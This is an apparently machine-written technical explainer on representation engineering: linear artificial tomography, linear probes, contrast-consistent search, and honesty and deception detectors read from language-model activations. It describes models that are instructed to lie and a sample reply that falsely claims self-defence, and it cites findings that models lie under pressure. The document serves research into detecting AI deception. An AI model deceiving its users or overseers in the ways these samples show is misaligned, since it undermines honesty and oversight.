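# Representation engineering and linear artificial tomography: finding directions in a language model's activations, and using them to read and steer it

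## Activations, directions and linear probes

Representation engineering is a family of methods for studying and controlling a large language model through its internal state, the numbers it computes while it processes text. A researcher chooses a concept, such as honesty, and looks for a pattern in those numbers that tracks it. The researcher can then read the model by measuring how strongly the pattern is present, or steer it by adding or removing the pattern while the model runs. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the field and introduced its basic reading method, linear artificial tomography (LAT).

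A model can output a falsehood because it lacks the right information, or even though its internal state contains that information. The output alone does not show which has happened, but a detector that reads the internal state might, and this possibility drives much of the interest in the field. Most methods assume that such a detector only needs to look for a single direction in a space of several thousand dimensions, so much of their usefulness depends on how far that assumption holds.

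### From tokens to activations

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream, and stress that each layer adds its result to the stream instead of replacing it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer $\ell$ computes

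$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention term brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and the feed-forward term transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The vector $h_\ell$ at one layer and one token position is called an activation, or in many papers a hidden state. LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta used in much of the early research, has 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, so a 20-token sentence yields 800 activations. To find which activations affect whether the model labels a statement true, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran the model on a prompt that ended with the true claim that Toronto is in Canada and saved every activation. They then ran it on the same prompt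 with Chicago in place of Toronto, replacing one activation at a time with its saved counterpart. The output moved towards "TRUE" when they replaced activations over the city name, over the statement's last word and full stop, or at the very end of the prompt, where the answer forms. They hypothesised that the activations over the last word and full stop represent whether the whole statement is true, and for LLaMA-2-13B they took their measurements over the full stop at layer 15.

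### Concepts as directions

No single coordinate of the residual stream has a special status. One could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that acts on it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for directions, which may run at any angle to the coordinates. In the account of Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a representation is linear if an activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each feature of the input:

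$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

Here $W_1$ is the direction for feature 1 and $x_1$ is how strongly that feature is present. The feature can be a complicated function of the text, because only the last step, from the feature to the vector, has to be linear.

The score of an activation $h$ along a direction $v$ is their dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

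$$s(h) = v \cdot h = \sum_j v_j h_j$$

In two dimensions, with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the activation $(2, 1)$ scores 2.0 and the activation $(-1, 0.5)$ scores −0.2. Since this $v$ has length one, the score is how far the activation extends along $v$. Comparing the score with a threshold gives a classifier.

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that did this when features were rarely active. Superposition causes interference, because a score along one direction picks up a little of every feature whose direction is not quite perpendicular to it. As a result, the direction along which a model represents a concept need not be the best direction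 for reading it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the example of two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap. A probe for "cat" recovers that feature perfectly if it is perpendicular to the "happy" direction, even though it then no longer lines up with the "cat" direction.

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than today's models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Such arithmetic worked inconsistently, however. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that one set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in earlier tests but under 30% in a larger one. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted simple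 classifiers to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers, which measure without disturbing. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced steering by prompt pairs. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to a model's activations while it was writing, which turned a sentence that began "I hate you because" into a declaration of love.

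All this work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature, and the weak form only some. There is reason to expect a good deal of linearity, because a network consists mostly of matrix multiplications and a later layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) derives linear representations from the next-token prediction objective and the tendencies of gradient descent, the standard training algorithm. That theory covers only the final layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

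The strong form is almost certainly false. The best-known counterexample comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), who found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that models represent the days of the week in a circle and use it for calendar arithmetic. But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) later moved an activation in Llama-3.1-8B steadily around the circle, in *Spokes, not a Ring*, and found that the model's output barely changed near each day and jumped between days. Mentioning a time of day shifted the representation by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. The days look more like seven separate states than points on a continuous circle, though a single direction still can't represent them all.

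Representation engineering needs only the weak form, but that form must hold for the particular concept being studied, and general evidence is of limited help in showing that it does. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is testable only once it specifies a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. Their example is a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against linearity until other researchers probed for "my piece or yours" and got 99%.

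### Three ways to fit a direction

Suppose a researcher has collected activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ from true and false statements and wants a direction that separates the two groups. Three standard methods for finding such a direction serve as reference points for the rest of the field.

Logistic regression is the usual supervised linear probe. It models the probability that a statement is true as

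$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible, with heavy penalties for confident mistakes. The direction is $w$. The method needs a label for every training example.

Difference in means also needs labels but no optimisation. It averages the activations of each class and subtracts:

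$$v = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

The resulting direction points from the mean activation of the false statements to the mean activation of the true ones. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe, and other papers call it DiffMean or mean difference.

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It subtracts the overall average $\bar h$ from the data and finds the direction of length one along which the activations spread out most:

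$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i \bigl(v \cdot (h_i - \bar h)\bigr)^2$$

This formula doesn't use truth labels. PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, so the concept sought must be the main source of variation in the dataset. When Marks and Tegmark took activations over the last word of each statement instead of the full stop, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that those ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true. PCA also doesn't determine the sign of $v$, since $-v$ fits equally well, but a few labelled examples are usually enough to decide which end means "true". LAT mostly applies PCA to differences between pairs of activations, which cancels out some of the unwanted variation.

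The three methods can find quite different directions in the same activations because each optimises something different. They are still in regular use. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares probes for true and false statements. It reports that logistic regression and another supervised linear classifier were the most accurate, and that difference in means was also reasonably accurate.

### Measuring how well a direction reads

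Accuracy depends on where one sets the threshold. A common alternative is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If three true statements score 3, 2 and 0.5, and three false ones score 1, 0 and −1, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. A value near 0 means that the direction separates the classes well but points the wrong way. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still misclassify new text if the scores there all shift to one side of a threshold fixed earlier.

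The choice of test data matters more than the choice of metric. An in-distribution test uses new examples of the same kind as the training examples, while an out-of-distribution test changes the topic, the sentence form or the situation. Results from Marks and Tegmark show why an in-distribution test is not enough. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. When "not" is inserted into the same statements, the correlation is −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely ending of "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that detected only how probable the text is would pass a test on new city statements but do worse than chance on the negated ones.

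### The case for working from the top down

Zou and colleagues also offer a philosophy for these methods, though the methods don't depend on it. Much work on the insides of networks at the time belonged to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model through its neurons and circuits (sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation). Zou and colleagues compare this to the Sherringtonian view in neuroscience, the view that cognition results from connections between individual neurons. They prefer the rival Hopfieldian view, which locates cognition in patterns of activity across populations of neurons. For a language model, that means taking representations as the unit of analysis and setting aside the lower-level mechanisms that produce them.

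Zou and colleagues give three reasons for studying representations rather than circuits. Complex systems show regularities that a study of the parts tends to miss, finding a circuit takes considerable manual effort, and networks built from residual layers keep working surprisingly well after researchers delete entire layers. They consider this last finding incompatible with a purely circuit-based account, but the argument seems weaker than they make it. If each layer only adds an increment to a shared vector, we should expect some tolerance to deletion, and Elhage and colleagues began their own analysis of circuits from that same additive structure. The analogy with the brain suggests a research programme but is not evidence about transformers, so experiments are needed to show whether population-level reading works.

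Zou and colleagues mostly treat the study of neurons and the study of representations as compatible, though one passage in their appendix opens by stating that "mechanisms are flawed for understanding complex systems". They accept that one could in principle derive representations from neurons, much as one could understand a program from its assembly code, and object only that this is often not the useful level. They want researchers to work from both ends and build "staircases" between them.

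A circuit-level researcher would reply that a direction does not explain the computation behind it. Elhage and colleagues want to reverse-engineer a transformer as a programmer reverse-engineers compiled software, hoping to explain current safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of future models. A direction that predicts truth at layer 15 does not reveal which components produced it, what evidence they used, or whether any later component uses it. Two different computations could produce the same reading on every test example but different readings on the next one. Zou and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They treat a successful reading as only a correlation, and ask for further experiments that stimulate or suppress the pattern, remove it, or remove it and then restore it. Such interventions can show that a pattern affects the output, but not how the model computes it.

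### Truthfulness and honesty

Zou and colleagues, following *Truthful AI* (Evans and colleagues, 2021), call a model truthful if it avoids asserting false statements, and honest if it asserts what it believes. A "belief" here need only be information that the model represents internally or gives consistently when nothing pushes it to answer otherwise. A model that repeats a common misconception it absorbed in training is honest but untruthful. A model that tries to deceive but has its facts wrong may make a true statement that is still a lie.

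Testing a model's truthfulness therefore requires an answer key, while testing its honesty requires an independent estimate of what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first establishes a model's belief, then puts the model under pressure to lie and checks whether its answers contradict that belief. In the paper's results, larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest, so progress on one property is little evidence of progress on the other.

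The distinction between the facts and the model's beliefs also affects what researchers can conclude from a probe. Marks and Tegmark chose simple statements that their models were very likely to understand, for which the facts and the model's beliefs nearly always agree. A direction that separates the true statements from the false ones might therefore track either the facts or the beliefs. To find out which, researchers need statements that the model gets wrong, or situations in which it answers against what it knows.

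## How linear artificial tomography extracts a direction

LAT uses different prompts for truthfulness and honesty. Zou and colleagues treat truthfulness as a concept, which a model can assess in any text, and honesty as a function, which a model can carry out while it writes. The rest of the procedure is nearly the same for both. Its outline comes from brain imaging, in which an experimenter gives a subject a task, records brain activity and fits a statistical model to the recordings. In LAT, the researcher designs a set of prompts, collects the model's activations and fits a linear model to them, which gives a direction that Zou and colleagues call a reading vector.

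### Prompts for concepts and prompts for functions

To extract a concept, the researcher places each text, or stimulus, inside a template. A template for truthfulness begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following", continues with the text, and ends "The amount of truthfulness is". The template is meant to make the model's activations at that point depend on how truthful the text is, so the model doesn't have to complete the sentence.

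The researcher words the template by hand for each dataset. For utility, meaning how good or pleasant a situation is, the template uses the word "happiness". For school science questions, it refers to the probability that an answer is correct, and for commonsense questions, the probability that it is plausible. LAT therefore extracts whatever the model associates with the chosen wording, which may not be quite the concept the researcher intended.

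Zou and colleagues tested the template on pairs of utility scenarios. In one pair, someone forgets to wear a mask on a visit to a nursing home or, in the more pleasant version, to a pet store. When they gave LLaMA-2-Chat-13B the scenarios without the template, LAT became much less accurate at picking the more pleasant one. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a companion post on the smaller 7B model, also calls the template "crucial to achieve good separability", though it reports no comparison without it. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the LAT paper, mentored the work behind the post, so the evidence comes from one circle of researchers, and it covers only one concept. The effect is easy to explain, though. At the end of a bare scenario, the model is predicting how the story continues, which may have little to do with happiness. After "The happiness of the scenario is", the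 next word depends on the quantity the researcher wants to read.

The template for a function has two versions, which are meant to make the model behave differently. One contains an experimental prompt that calls for the function, and the other contains a reference prompt that doesn't. To extract honesty, Zou and colleagues told the model to pretend to be an honest person in one version and a dishonest person in the other. To extract power-seeking, they described "an ambitious, power-seeking" person and "a docile, power-aversive" one. They used chat models because the method relies on the model following instructions. By default, the rest of the template holds instructions and responses from a general training dataset, with no labels for the function.

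Some topics, such as morality, suit both kinds of template. With the concept template, the model is asked to consider whether an action is acceptable, while with the function template it is told to pretend to be a highly moral or immoral person. Zou and colleagues recommend the concept version for monitoring a model's judgements, but found the function version better at tracking the model's own inclination to act immorally. Even with the function version, their indicator of immorality also responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text, and they concede that it may not reliably track intent.

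### Which tokens to read

To find a concept's direction, LAT by default reads the activation at the last token of the prompt. LLaMA and most other current language models are decoders, which learn to predict each token from the tokens before it. The activation at the last word of "The happiness of the scenario is" should therefore reflect the information the model uses to predict the answer.

The researcher can instead read the activations at the token that names the concept, such as "happiness". In a decoder, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the researcher has to use the mention that comes after the scenario. In an encoder, information flows in both directions, so the mention before the scenario is enough, and Zou and colleagues leave out the closing phrase.

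Accuracy on the utility scenarios was high at both positions, in the middle layers for the concept token and in the middle and later layers for the last token. Accuracy fell less at the concept token when the prompt contained a misleading hint, in which the user suggests a randomly chosen answer but asks for the model's view. With the 7B chat model, such hints cut accuracy on utility from 79.2% to 67.8% at the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% at the concept token, "happiness". This advantage was less consistent elsewhere. LLaMA splits "truthfulness" into "truth", "ful" and "ness", and on science questions the 70B model lost 22.5% of its accuracy at the last token, 15.4% at "truth" and 28.6% at "ness". It seems a researcher can't choose the position from first principles, even within a single word.

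For functions, Zou and colleagues collect activations at every token of the response, reasoning that the model has to engage with the function to produce each one. Formally, they cut the response off after its first token, then after its second, and so on, and take the last token's activation each time. In a decoder, later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so running the full response once and saving the activation at each token gives the same result. A 20-token response gives 20 activations per layer under each prompt.

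### From pairs to a reading vector

The researcher now has a collection of activations for each layer and treats each layer separately. For a concept, the first job is to divide the texts into pairs and subtract one activation from the other. Both texts in a pair sit in the same template, so much of what the template contributes cancels out. Zou and colleagues then normalise the difference, which ordinarily means dividing it by its length:

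$$d_i = \frac{h(s_i) - h(s_i')}{\|h(s_i) - h(s_i')\|}$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_i'$ are the two texts in pair $i$. Normalising matters because PCA works with squared distances. Without it, a difference ten times as long as another would count a hundred times as much, and a few unusual pairs could determine the result. The first principal component of the normalised differences is the reading vector $v$ for that layer.

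For a function, each pair contains the same response twice, once with the experimental prompt and once with the reference prompt. Zou and colleagues also reverse the order of subtraction in every second pair, because PCA subtracts the average difference and would otherwise remove any shift that all the differences share.

A typical set has between 5 and 128 pairs, while an activation has thousands of dimensions. The first principal component is a weighted sum of the centred differences used to compute it, so five pairs confine the reading vector to a space of at most five dimensions. If those pairs differ more in, say, length or topic than in truthfulness, the vector will track that difference instead. In their question-answering tests, Zou and colleagues used as few as three examples and averaged over ten random samples. They warn that a small fraction of runs can do much worse than the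 average because the first component has captured a superficial feature of the sample, and they expect better methods to reduce the problem.

PCA does not determine the sign of $v$, so the researcher sets it using labelled examples. Panda-guard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* contains a LAT reader adapted from Zou and colleagues' own code. For each labelled group of texts, the program checks whether the correct text has the highest or the lowest score. If the correct text scores lowest more often than highest at a given layer, the program flips the vector there. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a similar majority vote at each layer for a direction that separates correct programs from faulty ones.

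To score new text, the researcher puts it in the same template, takes the activation $h$ at the same position and computes

$$s(h) = v \cdot (h - m)$$

where $m$ is an average stored when fitting the PCA. Subtracting $m$ moves every score by the same amount, so it never changes which of two texts scores higher. That is all a multiple-choice test needs, since the researcher can score each candidate answer and pick the highest. A monitor that raises an alarm on a single text also needs a threshold, and the PCA fit doesn't supply one.

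### An honesty direction from prompt to score

vgel.me's *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, a tutorial with code, extracts an honesty direction from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model. It starts from about 300 simple true statements from Zou and colleagues' materials. Each statement goes into two prompts. One begins "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "untruthful". The opening of the statement then follows as though the model had begun to write it: first "The", then "The Earth", and so on. The program always leaves off the last five tokens so that the model has something to complete.

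For each opening, the program runs both prompts, saves the last token's activation at every layer and subtracts one from the other. The rest of the calculation is easier to follow with invented activations of only two numbers:

| Opening | Honest prompt | Untruthful prompt | Difference | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Earth" | (5, 3) | (2, −1) | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| "Water boils" | (1, 4) | (−3, 1) | (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) |

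Following Zou and colleagues, we reverse the second difference to get (−0.8, −0.6). The average of the two differences is then (−0.1, 0.1), and subtracting it leaves (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, −0.7). These lie on a line, so the first principal component is (0.71, 0.71) or its opposite. Along (0.71, 0.71), the honest activation for "The Earth" scores 5.7 and the untruthful one 0.7. The honest activation also scores higher in the second pair, so the positive sign is right. Without the reversal, PCA would have returned a perpendicular direction, along which the honest activation scores lower in one pair and higher in the other.

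The vector can now score any response, one token at a time. A token with activation (2, 1) scores 2.1, and one with activation (−1, 0.5) scores about −0.4, where a lower score means less honesty. A real model has a separate vector for each layer, and each vector applies to every token position, so the scores form a grid of layers by tokens. Zou and colleagues drew such grids for the first 40 tokens of two replies. In one, the model admits to a teacher that it copied a friend's homework. In the other, the model has been told that it killed someone and wants to avoid being caught, and it claims self-defence. The second grid showed visibly more dishonest activity. The paper's lie detector adds up these scores across layers.

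*AntiPaSTO* (2026), a paper on steering models towards honesty, explains why unfinished statements are useful here. The two prompts differ by one word, and their activations are about 95% identical. Yet the honest and dishonest versions would diverge if the model went on writing, so the paper concludes that the small remaining difference must contain the information about where they diverge. This conclusion is a little too strong, because layers after a middle layer can still fetch information from the earlier word "honest" or "dishonest", so the difference at the last token in that middle layer need not contain all of it. The difference also contains anything else that the changed word brings with it. In an example on vgel.me, the contrasting prompt for a vector representing intoxication with psychedelic drugs had to say "sober from psychedelic drugs", because "sober" alone mixed in the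 idea of alcohol.

Explanations differ for why the last few tokens should be dropped. The reason may be that once a true statement is complete, the supposedly dishonest speaker has told the truth, so the prompt no longer describes what happened. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), who train deception detectors on nearly the same prompts in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, drop the last five tokens so that a detector can't learn whether the statement is literally true. That reason seems weaker, because each statement appears under both prompts and a detector couldn't use its truth to tell them apart.

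Zou and colleagues' honesty vector distinguished honest from dishonest prompts with over 90% accuracy on new examples. This shows that the activations reveal which instruction the model received, but not that they reveal a lie the model tells without being instructed to. *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*, a critical post about the paper, adds that a direction might detect a lie already in the text rather than one the model is about to tell.

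### How far the method is unsupervised

Zou and colleagues call LAT unsupervised unless they state otherwise, which is a fair description of how they fit directions for concepts. They found that random pairs of unlabelled texts often vary enough for PCA to work, and that the model can even generate the texts itself. They see this as a particular advantage for very capable models, because human labels carry the annotators' biases and would be of little help in finding knowledge that humans don't have.

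The method uses labels after the fitting, to set the direction's sign and choose the layer. In one test, Zou and colleagues extracted a truthfulness direction from 50 unlabelled science questions and then used 25 labelled ones to make these two choices. One could also compute a difference in means from 25 labelled examples, so the method avoids less labelling than it seems to. But the labels determine much less here than in a supervised probe. For a model with 40 layers and two possible signs per layer, they are used to select one of 80 candidate directions that PCA has already produced, whereas logistic regression would use them to set several thousand weights.

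These choices still affect the results. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* tested random directions as a baseline, using labels only to point them towards higher utility. These directions reached about 60% accuracy in the later layers, compared with 50% for chance. The choice of layer can matter more. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Zou and colleagues' reading of the 13B chat model reached 54.2% in one setting when they chose the layer with validation examples, and 64.2% at the layer that turned out to be best. In most of the other settings, the gap was under four points.

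Researchers can also introduce human knowledge when they construct the pairs. For the concept of power, Zou and colleagues paired scenarios according to labelled rankings and found that pairs with a larger gap in power gave vectors that generalised better. For probability and risk, they had GPT-3.5 write events in a fixed order, from likely to unlikely or from risky to safe, so they knew the intended order in advance. Function templates build the contrast into the prompts, so the researcher knows which activation in each pair came from the honest prompt, and this knowledge is effectively a label.

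The critical post argues that somebody has to build a dataset that varies mainly along the wanted concept, and that in practice this is much like having labelled data. This seems right for functions and for carefully matched pairs. It is less convincing for random pairs of existing texts, where nobody has sorted the examples and it is mainly the template that draws out the concept. Even there, though, someone has chosen texts that differ in the right respect.

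### One name for several linear models

LAT is the name of the whole procedure, and PCA is only the usual choice for its last step. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey of the field, likewise describe that step as either PCA or a supervised linear probe. For the utility scenarios, Zou and colleagues compared five versions:

| Last step | How it obtains the direction | Labels needed to fit it |
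|---|---|---|
| Prompt difference | Subtracts the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love" | None, but someone must choose the words |
| PCA | Takes the first principal component of the activations | None |
| K-means | Sorts the activations into two clusters and subtracts one centre from the other | None |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average low-utility activation from the average high-utility one | Yes |
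| Logistic regression | Uses the weights of a classifier | Yes |

The PCA in this comparison ran on the activations themselves, without pairing, although Zou and colleagues recommend a paired version elsewhere in the paper. The companion post reports tests of both forms and lists them as separate methods. The critical post calls the paper confusing on this point because it presents all five linear models as variants of LAT, including logistic regression, the technique LAT seemed to be competing with. A result for "LAT" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which linear model produced it and whether that model used pairs.

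The prompts may affect what a direction can detect more than any later choice does. Natarajan and colleagues kept logistic regression as the last step and trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, varying the pair of honest and dishonest prompts, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer. They tested how well each probe detected deception in separate scenarios. The prompt pairs differed only in how they described honesty and deception, but the choice of pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, against 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B the prompts accounted for 71.0%. On Gemma they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31, and a wider range could have shown a larger effect of layer.

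## How latent knowledge is searched for without labels

Human labels don't help much where people are mistaken or don't know the answer, and the model's own answers are a poor substitute. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to earn high ratings may make errors the raters can't detect. They attribute both failures to the training objective, so they don't expect larger models alone to fix them.

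Burns and colleagues tried to answer yes-no questions from a model's activations, without using any labels or the model's own answers. The questions can be factual ("Are cats mammals?"), need a calculation ("Is 22+59=237?"), or come from any other task with two mutually exclusive answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Christiano, Cotra and Xu had earlier posed a similar problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge, but they wanted a solution that would hold in the worst case, while Burns and colleagues wanted to make progress on existing models.

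The task is possible only if the activations contain the answers, meaning that a supervised probe trained on them with labels would do well. The model must therefore be able to judge whether a statement is true, and must do so while processing the text. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear when both conditions hold.

### Contrast-consistent search

Without labels, a search needs another way to distinguish truth from the many other things a model represents. Burns and colleagues use the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so their probabilities should add up to one. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction that gives probabilities with this property.

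The researcher first turns each question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher then runs the model on both texts and saves the activation at the last token of each. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default.

The two activations in a pair differ in at least two ways. One comes from a text ending in "Yes" and the other from a text ending in "No", and one comes from a true statement and the other from a false one. To remove the effect of the words, the researcher averages the activations of all the Yes texts, averages those of all the No texts, and subtracts each average from its own set:

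$$\tilde h_i^+ = h_i^+ - \mu^+ \qquad\qquad \tilde h_i^- = h_i^- - \mu^-$$

Here $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the activations for question $i$ answered Yes and No. Suppose, with invented activations of two numbers, that the first number depends on the answer word and the second on whether the statement is true:

| Text | Activation | Average of its set | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are cats mammals? Yes" | (3, 2) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
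| "Are cats mammals? No" | (−3, −1) | (−3, 0) | (0, −1) |
| "Is 22+59=237? Yes" | (3, −2) | (3, 0) | (0, −2) |
| "Is 22+59=237? No" | (−3, 1) | (−3, 0) | (0, 1) |

In this example, the answer word accounted for most of the variation before the subtraction, and only the difference in truth remains afterwards. In real activations, other differences also remain. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most prominent remaining difference may not be truth, and proposes normalising within clusters of similar activations.

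The subtraction also relies on the correct answers being a mixture of Yes and No. If the correct answer to every question were Yes, every Yes text would be true, and subtracting $\mu^+$ would remove information about truth along with information about the word. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets to avoid this. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS on unbalanced sets of proposed solutions to school maths problems. CCS did significantly worse when every solution in the training set was correct, as one would expect. But they were surprised to find that when every solution was incorrect, it did about as well as on a balanced set, or better. Some information about truth could survive because the subtraction removes only an average, and the model may represent some statements as true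 more strongly than others, but that wouldn't explain why CCS did worse in only one of the two cases.

CCS next converts the activations $\tilde h_i^+$ and $\tilde h_i^-$ into probabilities $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ with the formula of logistic regression. Instead of fitting the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to labels, it chooses them to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \bigl(p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\bigr)^2$$

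$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p_i^+,\, p_i^-)^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. Setting $w$ and $b$ to zero achieves this trivially, because every statement then gets a probability of 0.5. The confidence loss rules this out, since it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. But the confidence loss alone also has a trivial solution, which is a large negative $b$ that gives every statement a probability near zero. To make both losses small, a probe must give one statement in each pair a probability near one and the other a probability near zero.

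Take $w = (0, 1)$ and $b = 0$ in the example above. The two statements about cats score 2 and −1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.27. The loss for this pair is

$$(0.88 - 0.73)^2 + 0.27^2 = 0.0225 + 0.0729 \approx 0.095$$

The probe averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. The result is about 0.8, which is above 0.5, so the answer is Yes. For the sum, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.73, so the average is about 0.2 and the answer is No.

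The loss for the sum is only 0.037, although its scores are those for cats with the signs reversed. The two losses differ because the confidence loss depends on how close a probability is to 0, but not on how close one is to 1. As a result, a probe that had to give every statement the same probability would have the lowest total loss at 0.4. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrects this by taking the minimum over $p^+$, $p^-$, $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which gives both pairs a loss of 0.037.

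### Restarts and the undetermined sign

Training starts from a random direction and adjusts $w$ and $b$, and different starts can lead to different probes. Burns and colleagues ran the training ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss, which they could identify without labels.

The effect of the random starting point on a CCS probe's accuracy depends on the dataset. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS probes from 30 random starts on activations from Llama-2-7B. On Amazon product reviews, every probe reached 94% accuracy. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%. Keeping the probe with the lowest loss helps only if lower loss goes with higher accuracy.

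The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Reversing the signs of $w$ and $b$ turns every probability $p$ into $1 - p$, which leaves both the consistency loss and the corrected confidence loss unchanged. In the example, the reversed probe would answer No about cats and Yes about the sum.

Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy on each test set with both signs and reported the higher figure. Farquhar and colleagues also used accuracy to settle the sign, and Canavan and colleagues chose the orientation with the higher AUROC. All of these procedures need the correct answers, though only to make a single choice between two options. The choice still affects how to read the results, because accuracy can never fall below 50%, and random guessing would score about 52% on average in a test of 400 questions, the usual size in Burns and colleagues' experiments.

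Someone using CCS on questions with unknown answers would need another way to settle the sign. Burns and colleagues suggest combining statements, though they claim only that this would work in principle. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "22+59=237" on opposite sides. One must then be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, while "or" gives a true one. Whichever side the "and" statement falls on is the false side. This requires the model to evaluate compound statements, and the probe to classify them as well as it does simple ones. Using a few easy questions with known answers would be simpler, provided that the direction has the same orientation on the hard questions.

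### What each loss contributes

Burns and colleagues base CCS on the idea that truth is consistent, and add the confidence loss to prevent the trivial solution at 0.5. Schouten and Bloem tested whether the confidence loss does anything else. They removed it and prevented the trivial solution by fixing the length of $w$ at one and discarding any directions in which the training data didn't vary. On statements about which country a city is in, average accuracy was 67%, compared with 99% for ordinary CCS. When they removed the consistency loss instead, accuracy was 98%.

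Their explanation is that consistency is too easy to achieve. Along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, every score is close to zero and every probability is close to 0.5, so all the pairs are consistent regardless of which statements are true. For a $w$ of fixed length, confident probabilities require a direction along which the activations vary widely. The confidence loss therefore pushes CCS towards high-variance directions, much as PCA favours them. This often helps, because truth is one of the main things that vary in a well-made set of contrast pairs.

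*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) describes CCS as a trade-off between the spread of the differences within pairs and the spread of the pairs' midpoints. It reports that a loss built directly from these two quantities is a good proxy for the original CCS loss.

### Contrastive representation clustering

Burns and colleagues also tried dropping the CCS loss altogether. In contrastive representation clustering (CRC), the researcher subtracts the averages as before and then takes the difference within each pair:

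$$d_i = \tilde h_i^+ - \tilde h_i^-$$

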